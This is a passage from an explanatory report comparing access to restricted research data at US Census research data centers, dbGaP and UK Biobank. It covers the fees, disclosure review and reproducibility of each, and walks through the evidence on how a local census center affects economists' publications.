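Researchers at different centers can work on the same project because all the centers connect to the same server. They can message each other inside the project space and use internet phones with some restrictions. This works well for co-authors who all have clearance and live near a center.

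Researchers must live in the United States throughout the project and may not work on it from another country, so the arrangement doesn't work for co-authors abroad. The Bureau suspends the clearance of anyone who works abroad for three months or more. An economist who spends a year at a university in London has to leave her analysis to colleagues at home and reapply when she returns.

Some researchers can work remotely within the United States. The Census Bureau began a small trial of remote access in 2019 and expanded it during the COVID-19 pandemic. A Bureau project qualifies only if all its data fall under Title 13, the Bureau's confidentiality law, and include no federal tax information. New researchers must still start in the secure room. Some other agencies allow remote work with some of their data, and others don't allow it.

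This rule helps researchers who use household surveys more than those who study companies. The economist investigating mergers needs business records that include tax information, so she has to keep going to the room no matter how experienced she is.

### Why intermediate results are hard to share

Every result must pass disclosure review before a researcher can discuss it outside the center. This applies to sample sizes as well as finished tables, and sometimes even to descriptions in words. Until the finding passes review, the economist can't tell an uncleared co-author that mergers seem to reduce wages by 4 percent.

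To take results out, a researcher fills in a form describing them, the people or firms they are based on, and how they fit her approved project. Her center's administrator checks the form and may ask for changes, and then a disclosure officer reviews it. The U.S. Census Bureau allows estimates from statistical models, which make up most of what researchers take out, and a limited number of summary statistics. Graphs, maps and statistics for small areas may need extra review. A study of the average effect of mergers across the country is therefore easier to get through review than one that maps wages by neighborhood.

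The Bureau strongly discourages researchers from sending out early results and replacing them later, because this can limit what they may release afterwards. Suppose the economist releases the total payroll of 12 factories in a county, which is $60 million. She then finds that one factory doesn't belong in her sample and asks to release the total for the other 11, which is $41 million. Each total might look safe by itself, but anyone who has both can subtract one from the other and learn that the missing factory's payroll is $19 million.

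Reviewers therefore have to consider each new result alongside everything the project has already released. If the first total is already public, they might have to block the corrected total she needs for her paper.

A researcher can instead ask to release only the signs of her estimates and whether they are statistically significant. The Bureau reviews these requests faster. Her co-author could then learn that mergers reduce wages and that the result is unlikely to be chance, but not whether the reduction is 1 percent or 20. Economists usually need the size to decide whether a finding is important, or so large that there must be a mistake in the code. The co-author could get clearance and join the project to see the numbers, but that takes months.

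The economist faces the same problem again when she submits her paper to a journal. If a referee asks for a new table, she has to go back to the room to produce it and allow about six weeks for disclosure review. A second round of requests could add another six weeks. With downloaded data, she could have sent the new table as soon as she finished it.

### Fees and computing costs

NIH does not charge researchers for dbGaP data, but their universities must pay for compliant computers. UK Biobank charges according to the data a project needs. The census centers charge outsiders much more, as this table of fees for three years shows.

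| Type of access | Fee for three years |
|---|---|
| UK Biobank: questionnaires, physical measurements and health records | £3,000 |
| UK Biobank: the above plus genotypes and laboratory tests | £6,000 |
| UK Biobank: the above plus images and genome sequences | £9,000 |
| UK Biobank: students and researchers in lower-income countries | £500 |
| Census center: researchers from member institutions | Usually none |
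| Census center: researchers from other institutions | $45,000–$60,000 |

UK Biobank's fees exclude value-added tax and computing costs. It also charges £1,000 for each extra institution, so a team from four universities would pay £12,000 for three years of access to the most detailed data. Extending a project costs between £1,000 and £3,000 a year at the standard rates.

UK Biobank doesn't charge for storing the data it supplies, but researchers pay for computing power, for storing data they upload and for moving files off the platform. UCSF Francis Lab's *UKBioBankRAP*, a set of notes on using the platform, lists prices of about £0.014 per gigabyte per month for storage and £0.04 per gigabyte for downloads. At those prices, a team that produced 10,000 gigabytes of files would pay about £1,700 a year to store them and about £400 to download them once.

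Paying for each analysis might also discourage the trial and error that helps people learn. A student can repeat a failed analysis at little extra cost on a cluster her university has already bought, but on the platform every large mistake adds to the bill. UK Biobank offers $500,000 a year in cloud credits to early-career researchers and those in lower-income countries, which should help some of them.

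At the census centers, most of the money goes to the host institution. The Census Bureau doesn't charge researchers directly for its data, according to its *FSRDC Network Fees*, but the host has to pay for staff, equipment and security. Nagaraj and Tranchero use an upper estimate of $185,000 a year for each center. Groups of universities often share this cost and usually waive fees for their own researchers. Everyone else customarily pays $15,000 to $20,000 per project per year, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Data Access Fees*.

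Other agencies in the network add their own charges. For projects approved in fiscal 2025, the Bureau of Economic Analysis set a fee of $7,546 for the first year and about $2,000 for each year after that. The National Center for Health Statistics charges at least $3,000 per project and may charge another $1,800 for Special Sworn Status.

Linking outside data on individuals costs even more. An economist might want to know whether people who took a state training course went on to earn more. To find them in census records, the U.S. Census Bureau uses details such as names, birth dates and Social Security numbers to give each person a code that appears across its datasets. In fiscal 2024, the Bureau told researchers to expect to pay at least $25,000 per dataset for this work. Every owner of the outside data must also sign an agreement, and the files typically become available about six weeks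 after the Bureau receives them.

If this economist worked outside a member institution, three years of access and one linked dataset would cost at least $70,000 to $85,000. If she also needed BEA data and had received approval in fiscal 2025, the total would rise to about $82,000 to $97,000. A large research grant could cover that, but a doctoral student would struggle to pay it.

A researcher's time may cost more than the fees. Some researchers who can't easily get to a center hire an assistant to get clearance and work there for them. Nagaraj and Tranchero report that even scholars at prestigious universities usually need outside grants to employ someone full-time. Distance from a center is therefore a bigger obstacle for researchers without funding.

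### Who can check a published result

A skeptical reader who wants to reproduce a result based on controlled data first needs her own approval to access the data, whereas with public data she could download the data and code and try the same day.

At dbGaP, a researcher can request the datasets used in a paper, download them and run the original team's code. This is reasonably practical for a laboratory that already has a compliant system. She may have trouble if the paper combined many studies, since she needs approval for every consent group the original team used.

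At a census center, checking someone else's result requires a full project. A researcher would have to go through the whole approval process and perhaps pay $15,000 or more for a year's access. Few economists will do this to check one table, particularly if they expect it to be correct.

A skeptic can more easily check the code. Researchers at the census centers can ask to take their programs out, and the Bureau usually reviews programs faster than results. By reading the code, she could discover, for example, that it mistakenly drops every firm that closed after a merger. But she couldn't tell how much the mistake changed the answer without running the corrected code on the data.

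UK Biobank requires researchers to publish their findings and to return their final dataset, along with the methods they used to create new variables. It can then add useful variables to the data it offers all its researchers, so later teams don't have to rebuild them. The returned datasets also give the charity a record of what each team analyzed.

An exact check on the platform is still difficult. Participant ID numbers differ between applications, so a second team can't use the original study's list and has to reconstruct the group from rules, such as everyone over 60 without a heart condition. The new group may also be slightly different, because some volunteers have withdrawn and health records have changed since the first analysis. A small difference in the result might come from these changes in the data rather than from an error.

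Journals generally make exceptions for confidential data, since they would otherwise have to reject much of the research that uses it. The American Economic Association's journals ask authors who cannot share their data to provide the code and explain how others can apply for access. A journal can also ask someone who already has access to run the code. But shared code can contain participant data. Collins warned researchers to check for this before posting code publicly, because UK Biobank will penalize anyone who releases data this way.

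Repositories could make published results easier to check by letting approved researchers open a finished project's workspace, with its data and code intact, solely to reproduce those results. At the census centers, the projects already run on the same servers, and a researcher with active clearance would not need a new background check. Reviewers would still need to control what she took out, but if she reported only whether the published numbers were correct, they would have little new information to review.

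## Census research data centers: who uses them and what they add to research output

Few economics papers use confidential census data, though the share has grown. Nagaraj and colleagues looked for these papers by searching for the acknowledgments that the Census Bureau expects researchers to print, and by obtaining lists of approved projects through freedom of information requests. They identified 589 among the 91,570 papers that US-based economists published in 158 journals between 1991 and 2019. The yearly share rose from 0.21 percent to 1.27 percent over that period, as the Bureau opened centers around the country.

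Many more economists cite research based on the data than use the data themselves. *U.S. Census Data in Economic Research* (Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero, 2024), an earlier draft of the same work, reports that almost 6 percent of economics papers cite at least one paper that used the data.

### Who uses the data

A low share of economists using the data doesn't prove that the approval process keeps people out, because many economists have no use for these records. Someone who studies monetary policy or builds theoretical models would not apply however fast approval was. About 58 percent of the papers that use the data are in labor economics or applied microeconomics, more than double those fields' share of other papers. Nobody has counted the economists who could benefit from the data, so we can't calculate uptake exactly. The nearest figure is Nagaraj and Tranchero's finding that 3.8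 percent of empirical economists in the United States had ever published a paper using the data.

Researchers who use the data tend to be well established. Their papers are more likely than others to have an author who had already published in a top-five journal, even after accounting for field, year, number of authors and seniority. Census papers are also more likely to have an author from a top-ten economics department (42 percent, compared with 35 percent of other papers).

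Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero (2025) conclude in *Restricted-Access Data in Economics* that use "remains largely limited to established researchers from prestigious institutions." That is a bit strong. Established researchers have an advantage, but by the paper's own figures, 41 percent of census papers have no author with an earlier top-five publication, and 58 percent have no author from a top-ten department.

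Younger economists often gain access as the junior member of a team. On census papers, the least experienced author had first published 6.8 years earlier on average, compared with 9.7 years on other papers, while the most experienced author was more senior than on other papers. Researchers told Nagaraj and colleagues that the junior co-author is usually the one who goes to the secure room.

This makes it hard to tell how much the data contribute to a paper's success. The draft's estimates show the advantage of census papers shrinking as the comparison gets closer:

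| Compared with papers | Chance of a top-five journal | Citations | Citations in policy documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same field and year | +7.8 percentage points | +93% | +232% |
| Also by the same author | +5.6 percentage points | +49% | +102% |
| Also in the same journal | – | +28% | +80% |

Comparing papers by the same author reduces the advantage of those using the centers' data by over a quarter for publication in top-five journals and by nearly half for citations. Economists may still save their best ideas for these data, so measuring the effect of access requires a change in access unrelated to the quality of the researcher or the idea.

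### Using new centers as a natural experiment

Researchers must use the data in a secure room, so when a center opens at a university, access becomes easier for its economists. They can walk across campus to reach the data, while economists elsewhere still have to travel. The data and the rules are the same for both groups.

The Census Bureau and its partners opened 31 centers between 1994 and 2019, starting in Boston. Twelve had opened by the end of 2010. Nagaraj and Tranchero used this gradual expansion to estimate how easier access affects economists' work. Theirs is the strongest causal study of a gated repository.

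They started with the American Economic Association's database of economics publications and matched authors to the association's membership lists. They left out anyone who had worked for the Census Bureau or a partner agency, since such people might have special access. A machine-learning program then classified each paper as empirical or theoretical. They counted an economist as empirical if most of her first five papers were empirical.

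This left 10,060 empirical economists, whom they followed from 1990 to 2019 for a total of 155,720 researcher-years. About 79 percent never worked at an institution with a center. Another 532 had a center from the time they entered the data, 928 gained one when it opened at their institution, and 615 gained one by moving.

The main regression is:

yᵢⱼₜ = α + β·PostFSRDCⱼₜ + μᵢ + (δₜ × ωⱼ) + εᵢⱼₜ

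- yᵢⱼₜ is the outcome for economist i at university j in year t, such as her number of papers in top journals that year.
- α is a constant.
- PostFSRDCⱼₜ is 0 before the economist has a center at her university and 1 afterwards. It stays at 1 if she later moves away, because papers can take years to appear.
- β is the effect of interest, the average change in the outcome once she has a local center.
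- μᵢ is a separate adjustment for each economist. It absorbs anything about her that doesn't change, such as lasting differences in talent.
- δₜ × ωⱼ is a separate adjustment for each year within each of seven tiers of universities, grouped by research ranking. It absorbs changes that affect all universities of similar standing, such as journals becoming keener on empirical work.
- εᵢⱼₜ is whatever the other terms don't explain.

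Suppose an economist publishes an average of 0.10 top papers a year before her university opens a center and 0.16 afterwards. Over the same years, similar economists at same-tier universities without a center go from 0.10 to 0.13. Her output rose by 0.06, but 0.03 of that would probably have happened anyway, so the estimated effect is the remaining 0.03.

### What changed after a center opened

Nagaraj and Tranchero found increases in every outcome they looked at. The ranges in the table come from two versions of the regression with different controls.

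| Outcome per economist per year | Average | Change with a local center | Change relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers using the confidential data | 0.005 | +0.006 | +116% to 118% |
| Papers citing research that used the data | 0.041 | +0.011 to 0.018 | +26% to 42% |
| Papers in top journals | 0.126 | +0.023 to 0.024 | +18% to 19% |
| Papers weighted by citations | 4.9 | +1.24 to 1.71 | +25% to 35% |
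| Papers cited in policy documents | 0.252 | +0.036 | +14% |

"Top journals" here means 19 journals, including the top five and the leading journals in fields such as labor and health economics. Citations count only if they were made within five years of publication.

The 118 percent increase in use is large in relative terms because the starting point is so low. In a typical host department of 45 economists, an extra 0.006 papers per economist per year means about one more paper using the data every four years. The same department would also publish about one more top-journal paper every year.

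The timing seems consistent with a real effect. Use of the data rises gradually after a center opens and levels off after three to five years. The number of top publications stays low for the first few years and then climbs, as we would expect if researchers need time to get approval, do the work and get it through peer review.

Nagaraj and Tranchero suggest that policymakers cite the work more because it is better, though the study doesn't test this directly. The extra policy citations don't seem to come from economists switching to policy topics, since their abstracts were no more likely to mention policy after a center opened.

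### Most of the gain came from economists who did not use the data

A local center adds about 0.006 papers using census data and 0.023 papers in top journals. Even if all the extra census papers appeared in top journals, they would account for only about a quarter of the increase in top-journal papers.

The same gap appears for whole universities. After opening a center, a university publishes about 0.2 more papers a year using the data and 1.7 more papers a year in top journals, so something other than direct use of the data must explain most of the increase in top-journal papers.

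Nagaraj and Tranchero checked this by rerunning the regressions without anyone who had ever published with the data. The effects on top publications, citation-weighted papers and policy-cited papers each fell by 21 to 25 percent (for top publications, from 0.0230 to 0.0181). So economists who never published with the data still gained most of the benefit.

Their explanation is that a center exposes economists to new questions and methods through their colleagues. They give the example of Chang-Tai Hsieh, an economist at Berkeley, whose campus opened a center in 1999. He learned what the data could do only when a graduate student described using them for a dissertation. Hsieh and Peter Klenow then used the data to study how much output China and India lose because capital and labor go to the wrong factories. Their 2009 paper had more than 3,850 citations by the end of 2019.

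Hsieh later used the data, but a colleague could learn from the same conversation without ever applying for access. She might see that the method would work on another country's records, or that she could answer an old question in her field with tax data she can get more easily.

Some results fit this account. Economists with a local center became about 9 percent more likely to publish on topics common in census research. They also wrote more papers that mentioned administrative data (records that governments collect to run taxes and programs) or quasi-experimental methods, which use events such as a change in the law to estimate cause and effect. These counts exclude papers that used the census data.

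But the evidence for a change of direction is weaker than it first appears. The increase was 1.39 percentage points for census-related topics, which was statistically significant, and 1.23 points for other topics, which was not. The estimates for administrative data and ordinary surveys were also close, at 0.0033 and 0.0032 papers a year. When two estimates are this close, finding that only one is significant is little evidence that they differ.

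Nagaraj and Tranchero also found that the gains were limited to non-users who had cited census research or had relatively many colleagues using the data. The colleague result supports the idea that non-users learn by contact. The citation result is harder to interpret, because an economist whose output rises for an unrelated reason writes more papers and so has more chances to cite census research. That would put her in the group that appears to benefit.

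### Testing the result

Universities may have opened centers when they were already investing in empirical economics. That investment could have raised everyone's output, which would explain the large effect on non-users.

Nagaraj and Tranchero interviewed nine administrators and users to find out how the locations were chosen. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which helped pay for new centers, wanted researchers in different parts of the country to have similar access, so a strong university could go without a center if there was already one nearby. Stanford didn't get one until 2010, largely because Berkeley was about 40 miles away. Some centers also opened years after winning their grant, so the exact timing depended partly on luck.

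But the interviews also showed that a successful application usually needed many potential users and at least one influential local economist to push for it. A department with both might well have been improving already.

If so, output at host universities should have been rising relative to similar universities before the centers opened, but it wasn't. Excluding the economists who had applied for the NSF grants also barely changed the results, and the effect on top publications was 0.022. Among economists at institutions that did not host a center but were within 10 miles of one, top publications rose by 0.0135. Those economists probably had little to do with bringing the center to the area, and we would expect a smaller effect if they had farther to travel.

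The effect does not appear to come from good economists moving to universities with centers, which would shift papers from one campus to another without adding any. Excluding everyone who gained access by moving raised the effect slightly, to 0.028. Host universities did not grow faster or attract more highly cited economists after opening a center.

Theorists provide a further test because they have little use for the data. If a center raised their output too, the cause would probably be something else at the university. The estimated effect on their top publications was close to zero, and Nagaraj and Tranchero describe the results for theorists as "precisely estimated zeros." That description fits the results for data use, but the estimate for top publications is less precise. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.029 papers a year to a gain of 0.027. That range includes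 the gain of 0.023 found for empirical economists, so this test can't rule out a general improvement at host universities.

They also compared empirical economists with theorists at the same university in the same year, which removes the effect of anything that helped the whole department equally. The gap in top publications widened by 0.045, nearly twice the main estimate. Part of this may reflect the profession's long shift toward empirical work, which helped empirical economists everywhere. Comparing only empirical economists at the same university avoids most of that problem. Those in fields where census data are most useful, such as labor and international economics, gained 0.036 more top publications than their colleagues in other fields.

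Two checks weaken the top-journal result. Because centers opened at different times, an ordinary regression can give a wrong estimate by comparing places that get a center later with places that already have one. A newer method that avoids this problem gave a similar estimate for top publications, 0.0195, but the confidence interval, −0.012 to 0.051, includes zero. In the other check, economists counted as having access if their institution belonged to the consortium (a group of institutions sharing the cost) that ran a center. The estimated effect was then only 0.0065 and not significant.

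Among empirical economists, the effect on citation-weighted output was statistically significant in all of these checks, including the two where the effect on top-journal papers was not. The increase in use of the data also held under the newer method. We can therefore be fairly confident that a local center leads to more use of the data and more influential work. It probably also leads to more top-journal papers, but the 18 percent figure is uncertain.

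Top-journal papers are also an imperfect measure of science as a whole, because these journals publish a limited number of papers each year. If an economist at Berkeley gets a paper accepted because of the new center, the journal may reject one from Ohio that it would otherwise have taken. The regression would count Berkeley's gain and could also count Ohio's loss as part of the difference between them. Citations and policy mentions are less constrained, though readers' attention is limited too.

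### Easier access compared with harder access

The study compares easier gated access with harder gated access. Economists with a local center still had to go through the whole approval process. Those without one could go through the same process and travel to a center, or find a co-author who lived near one.

The study has no comparison group of economists with open access to the same records, so the 18 percent rise in top publications doesn't show how much of the benefit of open access remains under controlled access.

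It does show how much distance, one part of the gate, can reduce use. The increase in use from a local center was larger than the average level of use. If other universities would respond as the hosts did, economists without a center were using the data less than half as much as they would have with one nearby. That estimate doesn't count anyone put off by the proposal, the clearance or the output checks. In the product from the first section, a local center mainly raises uptake and leaves the eligibility rules unchanged.

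About 15 percent of census papers appeared in top-five journals throughout the period, even as the number of papers grew. Easier access could have lowered this share by bringing in weaker projects, since only economists with very promising ideas may bother to make the trip to a center when it takes a whole day.

New datasets may have helped keep that share steady. Nagaraj and Tranchero found that papers using an older manufacturing database became less likely to reach a top-five journal over time, perhaps because researchers had already answered the best questions. A newer database covering businesses in all sectors gave them more to study. The typical project could therefore have become somewhat weaker while better data kept the share at 15 percent. That figure also reflects only an expansion from very few papers to slightly more, all of which had passed the Bureau's review.

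### Distance, money and career stage

Use of the data falls by more than half 50 miles from a center. Even Klenow, who was at Stanford before it had a center, told Nagaraj and Tranchero that the paper on China and India would probably never have started without a co-author at Berkeley.

Researchers with funding can overcome distance more easily because they can pay for an assistant. Beyond five miles from a host institution, the users were mainly economists who had acknowledged outside funding in their papers. Distance also had less effect on economists at top-20 departments and at consortium institutions.

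These comparisons don't isolate the effect of money. Economists who win grants may be more ambitious or better organized, and more willing to put up with the application process. But the pattern matches what users described in interviews, and it helps explain why established researchers are overrepresented.

The slow start is another problem for people early in their careers. An assistant professor usually has about seven years to win tenure, and one administrator called depending on a new census project in the first year "dangerous". Doctoral students who begin early enough can do well, since they may already have results when they start their first job. A young economist's chance to build a career on the data can therefore depend on whether her graduate school was near a center.

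Remote access could make distance matter less, but the study can't show by how much, because the Census Bureau's remote-access trial began only in the last year of the data. By mid-2021 the trial had 83 approved projects. It did not allow the use of tax records, which ruled out several of the most popular datasets, including the Bureau's longitudinal register of US businesses and its records linking workers to their employers.

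### Whether a new center is worth the cost

Nagaraj and Tranchero examined whether a group of universities would get enough research from a new center to justify paying for it. They took the Bureau's upper estimate of $185,000 a year in running costs and assigned 77 percent of that to economics, the discipline's share of projects. They also assumed $300,000 of start-up funding from the NSF and counted costs and benefits over 20 years.

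For the benefits, they calculated the number of extra top-journal papers each year as:

extra papers = (45 × 0.023) + (24 × effect at partners × number of partners)

The first part is the gain at the host institution, which has 45 economists. The second is the gain at the other consortium members, which have 24 each. For the effect at partner institutions, the calculation uses a range of assumed values from 0.005 to 0.025.

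They then estimated the value of a top-journal paper. Their preferred figure, $26,916, is based on salaries. Getting tenure at a leading campus instead of having to move to a lower-ranked one is worth about $472,000 over a career, and one more publication raises the chance of tenure by 5.7 percentage points. They multiplied these two numbers to get the value of a paper. Two other methods gave about $30,000 and $31,000.

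With four partners and an effect of 0.015 at each, a paper would have to be worth $47,094 for the center to break even, which is well above all three estimates. With eight partners it would have to be worth $29,772, which is within their range. The result depends heavily on the assumed effect at partners. The consortium estimate from the robustness checks was only 0.0065, and putting that into the formula raises the break-even values considerably:

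| Effect at partner institutions | Break-even value with 4 partners | Break-even value with 8 partners |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 (assumed) | $47,094 | $29,772 |
| 0.0065 (estimated for consortium members) | About $70,000 | About $51,000 |

Nagaraj and Tranchero nevertheless conclude that the value is clear for medium-sized consortia and that the network should expand. On these figures, their conclusion requires partners to benefit much more than the consortium estimate suggests, or universities to value papers more highly than the salary calculation implies. A large host department could also be enough.

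The case for centers looks better when they compare centers with research grants. An earlier study of NSF funding for economists implies that $100,000 in grants produces about 0.48 extra top papers. They put the figure for a center with a mid-sized consortium at 3.14, about 6.5 times as many. Their formula reaches 3.14 by assuming five partners and an effect of 0.025 at each, slightly more than at the host. Lowering the effect at each partner to 0.0065 gives about 1.4 papers, still nearly three times the figure for grants. Even if the partners didn't benefit, a center would produce about 0.8.

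All of these figures depend on the gains to economists who don't use the data. The formula includes about one extra paper a year in a top journal at the host, but direct use of the data accounts for only about a quarter of a paper in any journal. If the gains to non-users are smaller than estimated, a center's cost per paper rises quickly.

A university salary is also a poor measure of a paper's value to the public. One good estimate of how a tax credit affects employment could be worth far more than $27,000, and many papers could be worth less. The calculation leaves out improvements to the Census Bureau's own data and the value of training doctoral students, both of which would favor the centers. It also leaves out the risk to privacy and the host's cost of providing the space.

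Most of a center's costs are fixed, so it needs a reliable group of users. Carnegie Mellon University opened the second center in the network in 1997 and closed it in 2004 because too few people used it. Several institutions shared later centers, which spread the cost and brought in more potential users.

### Research that moves to other countries

Economists who find the US process too slow can sometimes use another country's records. In *Expanding Access to Administrative Data for Research in the United States*, Card, Chetty and colleagues (2010) argued that the United States "generally lags far behind" other countries in making administrative records available to researchers. They considered these records essential for good research on public policy because they cover far more people than surveys and suffer less from missing answers and measurement error. They worried that researchers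 would turn to countries with more accessible data and that the United States could lose its lead in empirical economics, so they urged the NSF to make direct, secure access a top priority.

Some of those countries, particularly in Northern Europe, let approved researchers analyze confidential records over a secure connection from their own offices. Access is still gated, but researchers don't have to live near a secure room.

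Users of the census centers told Nagaraj and Tranchero that the obstacles to using census data affect what they study. One described deciding whether slightly better US data were worth a nine-month wait. Another suggested that these obstacles had encouraged economists to adopt foreign data. Nagaraj and Tranchero also think the availability of Scandinavian records may be one reason relatively few papers use the Bureau's data linking workers to employers.

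It is plausible that US restrictions have pushed research projects abroad, but the evidence is mostly testimony. Nobody has counted how many projects moved for that reason, and some economists would have chosen Danish or German data anyway because those records contain information the American ones lack.

How much the move matters depends on the research question. An economist testing a general theory of how firms set wages may learn as much from Danish employers as from American ones, but Danish records won't help her explain why wages stagnated in Ohio. She publishes a paper either way, so a count of publications would show no loss even if the question about Ohio went unanswered.

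## dbGaP and UK Biobank: usage and publications

The evidence on dbGaP and UK Biobank consists mostly of counts of users, requests and papers, and these vary several-fold depending on what people count. Neither repository offers a natural experiment like the opening of new census centers.

### Requests and users at dbGaP

In roughly the first seven years of dbGaP, 2,221 investigators gained access to 304 studies and produced 924 publications, according to *Data use under the NIH GWAS Data Sharing Policy and future directions* (Paltoo, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2014). By July 1, 2018, the access committees had approved 42,292 data access requests, according to NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*.

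In *If You Share It, Will They Come?*, a set of slides on who reuses biomedical data, Federer counted only 9,444 requests in roughly dbGaP's first decade, from 5,260 people at 1,230 institutions. This total probably differs from NIH's because NIH can count several data access requests for one project, while each request in Federer's count covered about 11 datasets on average.

The newest figures, from NIH's 2026 filing on dbGaP's paperwork, are a yearly average of 1,123 principal investigators and 4,430 data access requests, or about four requests per investigator. The number of requests is only slightly higher than the average of 3,800 approvals a year up to 2018, though the archive has grown a great deal since then.

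Demand may have leveled off, but the number of requests can also fall when access gets easier. NCBI now groups some studies into collections by consent group, disease or funding project. A researcher can ask for a whole collection in one request, so someone who once needed ten requests to study a disease might now need one.

The number of investigators also understates how many people work with the data. Only the investigator applies, but NIH (2018) also counts staff and trainees under the investigator's direct supervision as approved users. If each of the 1,123 investigators supervised three people, about 4,500 people would be using the data.

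*Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* (2014) reports a survey of the International Genetic Epidemiology Society, whose members are among the scientists most likely to want dbGaP data. Of the 27 percent of members who replied, 43 percent had received data from dbGaP. Recipients may have been more likely to reply, but even if no other member had received data, uptake would have been about 12 percent. That is well above the 3.8 percent of empirical economists who had published with census data, although receiving data is easier than publishing a paper with them.

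### How use varies across dbGaP's studies

The requests in Federer's analysis average about 103 for each of dbGaP's 1,014 datasets. We can infer little about the typical dataset from this average, which would be almost the same if a tenth of the datasets attracted 900 requests each and the rest attracted 14 each.

Popular datasets tend to stay popular. In *Who, What, When, Where, and Why?*, Federer (2019) found that requests in a dataset's first year explained 73 percent of the variation in its total requests, and those in its first three years explained 87 percent. Part of this relationship is automatic if the totals include those early requests. Federer also found that researchers request data on common diseases more often than data on rare ones.

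A rarely requested dataset can still be valuable. A dataset on a rare disease might attract five requests because only five laboratories in the world work on that disease, and all five might get what they need. To measure its uptake, we would need to know how many researchers could have used it.

Federer classified 72 percent of proposed uses of dbGaP data as meta-analysis, which here means combining datasets to answer a question. Another 11 percent were for developing statistical methods and 5 percent for software. Only 2 percent were to answer a new question with a single dataset.

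Federer found only 11 proposals to reanalyze data to check someone else's work, or 0.05 percent of the total. Such checks are fairly practical at dbGaP because researchers can download the data, so the low figure suggests that they have little incentive to do them, whatever the access rules. Some may also check earlier results during projects they describe as something else.

### UK Biobank's users and growth

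UK Biobank is much more heavily used, though sources count its researchers differently. In a *BMJ* editorial, *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, Rocher and Morley (2026) write that more than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have used the data and contributed to over 18,000 papers. UK Biobank's *Report and Financial Statements* (2025) gives the same figures for September 30, 2025, but describes the 22,000 as researchers actively using the data. Wikipedia's *UK Biobank* gives a larger number, 30,000 researchers from over 90 countries who have registered since 2012.

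| What the number measures | Researchers |
|---|---|
| Registered since 2012 | 30,000 |
| "Active" in September 2025 | More than 22,000 |
| Trained to use the online platform | 15,000 |
| Used the platform in a typical month | 3,000 |

Registration only establishes that someone is a genuine researcher, so the 30,000 can include people who never joined a project or who left years ago. The 22,000 are probably the people named on current projects. That would be nearly six people for each of the roughly 3,800 projects in progress, which is plausible. But UK Biobank isn't consistent about this, since the foreword to its annual report links the same 22,000 people to about 5,000 projects "to date."

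Only 3,000 of the 22,000 UK Biobank researchers described as active, about one in seven, use the platform each month. Some of the others may have been working on copies they had already downloaded, writing papers, or listed on an application without using the data. The 22,000 figure isn't directly comparable with dbGaP's 1,123 investigators a year, because it includes whole teams and dbGaP's counts only the people who lead them.

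The number of new projects shows the growth more clearly:

| Year | New UK Biobank projects |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 133 |
| 2018 | 266 |
| 2019 | 390 |
| 2020 | 442 |
| 2021 | 430 |
| 2022 | 548 |
| 2023 | 744 |
| 2024 | 798 |
| 2025 | 1,391 |

UK Biobank had approved 7,653 applications by September 2025, but its foreword mentions only about 5,000 projects. UK Biobank doesn't explain the difference. Some successful applicants may have been waiting for contracts, and others may have decided not to pay the fee. If so, the approval rate overstates how many applicants get to use the data.

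The number of papers has grown even faster than the number of projects. UK Biobank data had produced just over 600 papers by mid-2019. According to Wikipedia, the total had passed 9,000 by November 2023, and it then doubled in less than two years. Half of all papers using UK Biobank data are therefore very recent, which matters when judging their quality.

### Who gets access

Researchers in the United States made 5,773 of the dbGaP requests whose location Federer analyzed, or 67.8 percent, although the country has only 11.6 percent of the world's universities. Britain came next with 471 requests, followed by Canada with 301 and Germany with 223. The access process might explain some of this, since American universities have more practice with NIH's systems. But the United States also does a large share of the world's genetics research, so comparing its share of requests with its share of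 universities exaggerates the imbalance.

Established researchers, such as full professors and directors, made 48.6 percent of dbGaP requests. Assistant professors and others early in their careers made 19.2 percent, and students and fellows made 1.4 percent. These figures mainly reflect NIH's eligibility rules. A doctoral student might do all the analysis for a project that is counted under her supervisor's name.

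UK Biobank's users are more international. By 2019, about three-quarters of its registered researchers and two-thirds of its applications came from outside Britain, according to Conroy and colleagues. More than 700 institutions had published with the data. The Broad Institute and Harvard in the United States, the University of Queensland in Australia and the Karolinska Institute in Sweden were among the foreign institutions that had published the most.

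China has since become a major user of UK Biobank, accounting for one in five successful applications, according to Rocher and Morley. This led intelligence officials to express concern in 2025. NIH now bars Chinese institutions from dbGaP, so a geneticist in Shanghai could have been eligible for UK Biobank but not dbGaP, regardless of her project's merits.

Few projects come from poorer countries. UK Biobank set up a fund in 2023 to cover the application costs of researchers in lower-income countries, including India, Brazil and South Africa. By August 2025, the fund had supported 60 projects for about $39,000, or $650 each. UK Biobank says the fund supports over half of all current projects in the eligible regions, so those regions have at most about 120 projects, or 3 percent of the total.

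UK Biobank also reports that projects from these countries increased sharply after the fund began, which suggests that even modest fees had kept researchers out. The evidence is weak, because projects were increasing everywhere and some of the 60 teams might have paid the fee themselves without the fund. But at $650, it is inexpensive to test whether fees keep researchers out.

Companies accounted for 12 percent of UK Biobank's registered researchers in 2019. They make up a much larger share of the few applicants who want to test the stored blood and urine, and submitted 13 of the 22 such applications that UK Biobank had completed or was processing in 2025. UK Biobank used to consider insurers on the same terms as everyone else, but in January 2025, after consulting participants and ethics advisers, it decided to stop approving them, even for health-related projects.

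### Why UK Biobank produces so many papers

UK Biobank trailed dbGaP in publications before overtaking it. Conroy and colleagues counted 600 UK Biobank papers just over seven years after it opened, while dbGaP had produced 924 after a similar period. UK Biobank promised academic and commercial researchers equal treatment from the beginning, so its founding rules can't explain the later surge on their own.

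Better data are the most obvious explanation. UK Biobank released genetic data on all its participants in 2017, and the number of new projects doubled the next year. By 2019, about three-quarters of applications asked for genetic data. UK Biobank also links later increases in applications to its releases of genome sequences and protein measurements.

But UK Biobank made applying easier at about the same time. In February 2018 it replaced a two-stage application with a single form. The average wait for data fell from 69 weeks in 2013 to 24 weeks by the end of 2018. Both changes should have attracted more researchers, but we can't tell from the yearly totals how much each contributed.

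Refusals probably explain very little of the difference between the two repositories. Conroy and colleagues report that UK Biobank approved 99 percent of applications for data alone, compared with 79 percent at the early dbGaP committee that Ramos and colleagues studied. If that committee had approved every application, it would have approved about 27 percent more projects, which is far too few to account for the difference. A permissive review could matter more by convincing researchers that applying is worth the effort, an effect that approval rates don't measure.

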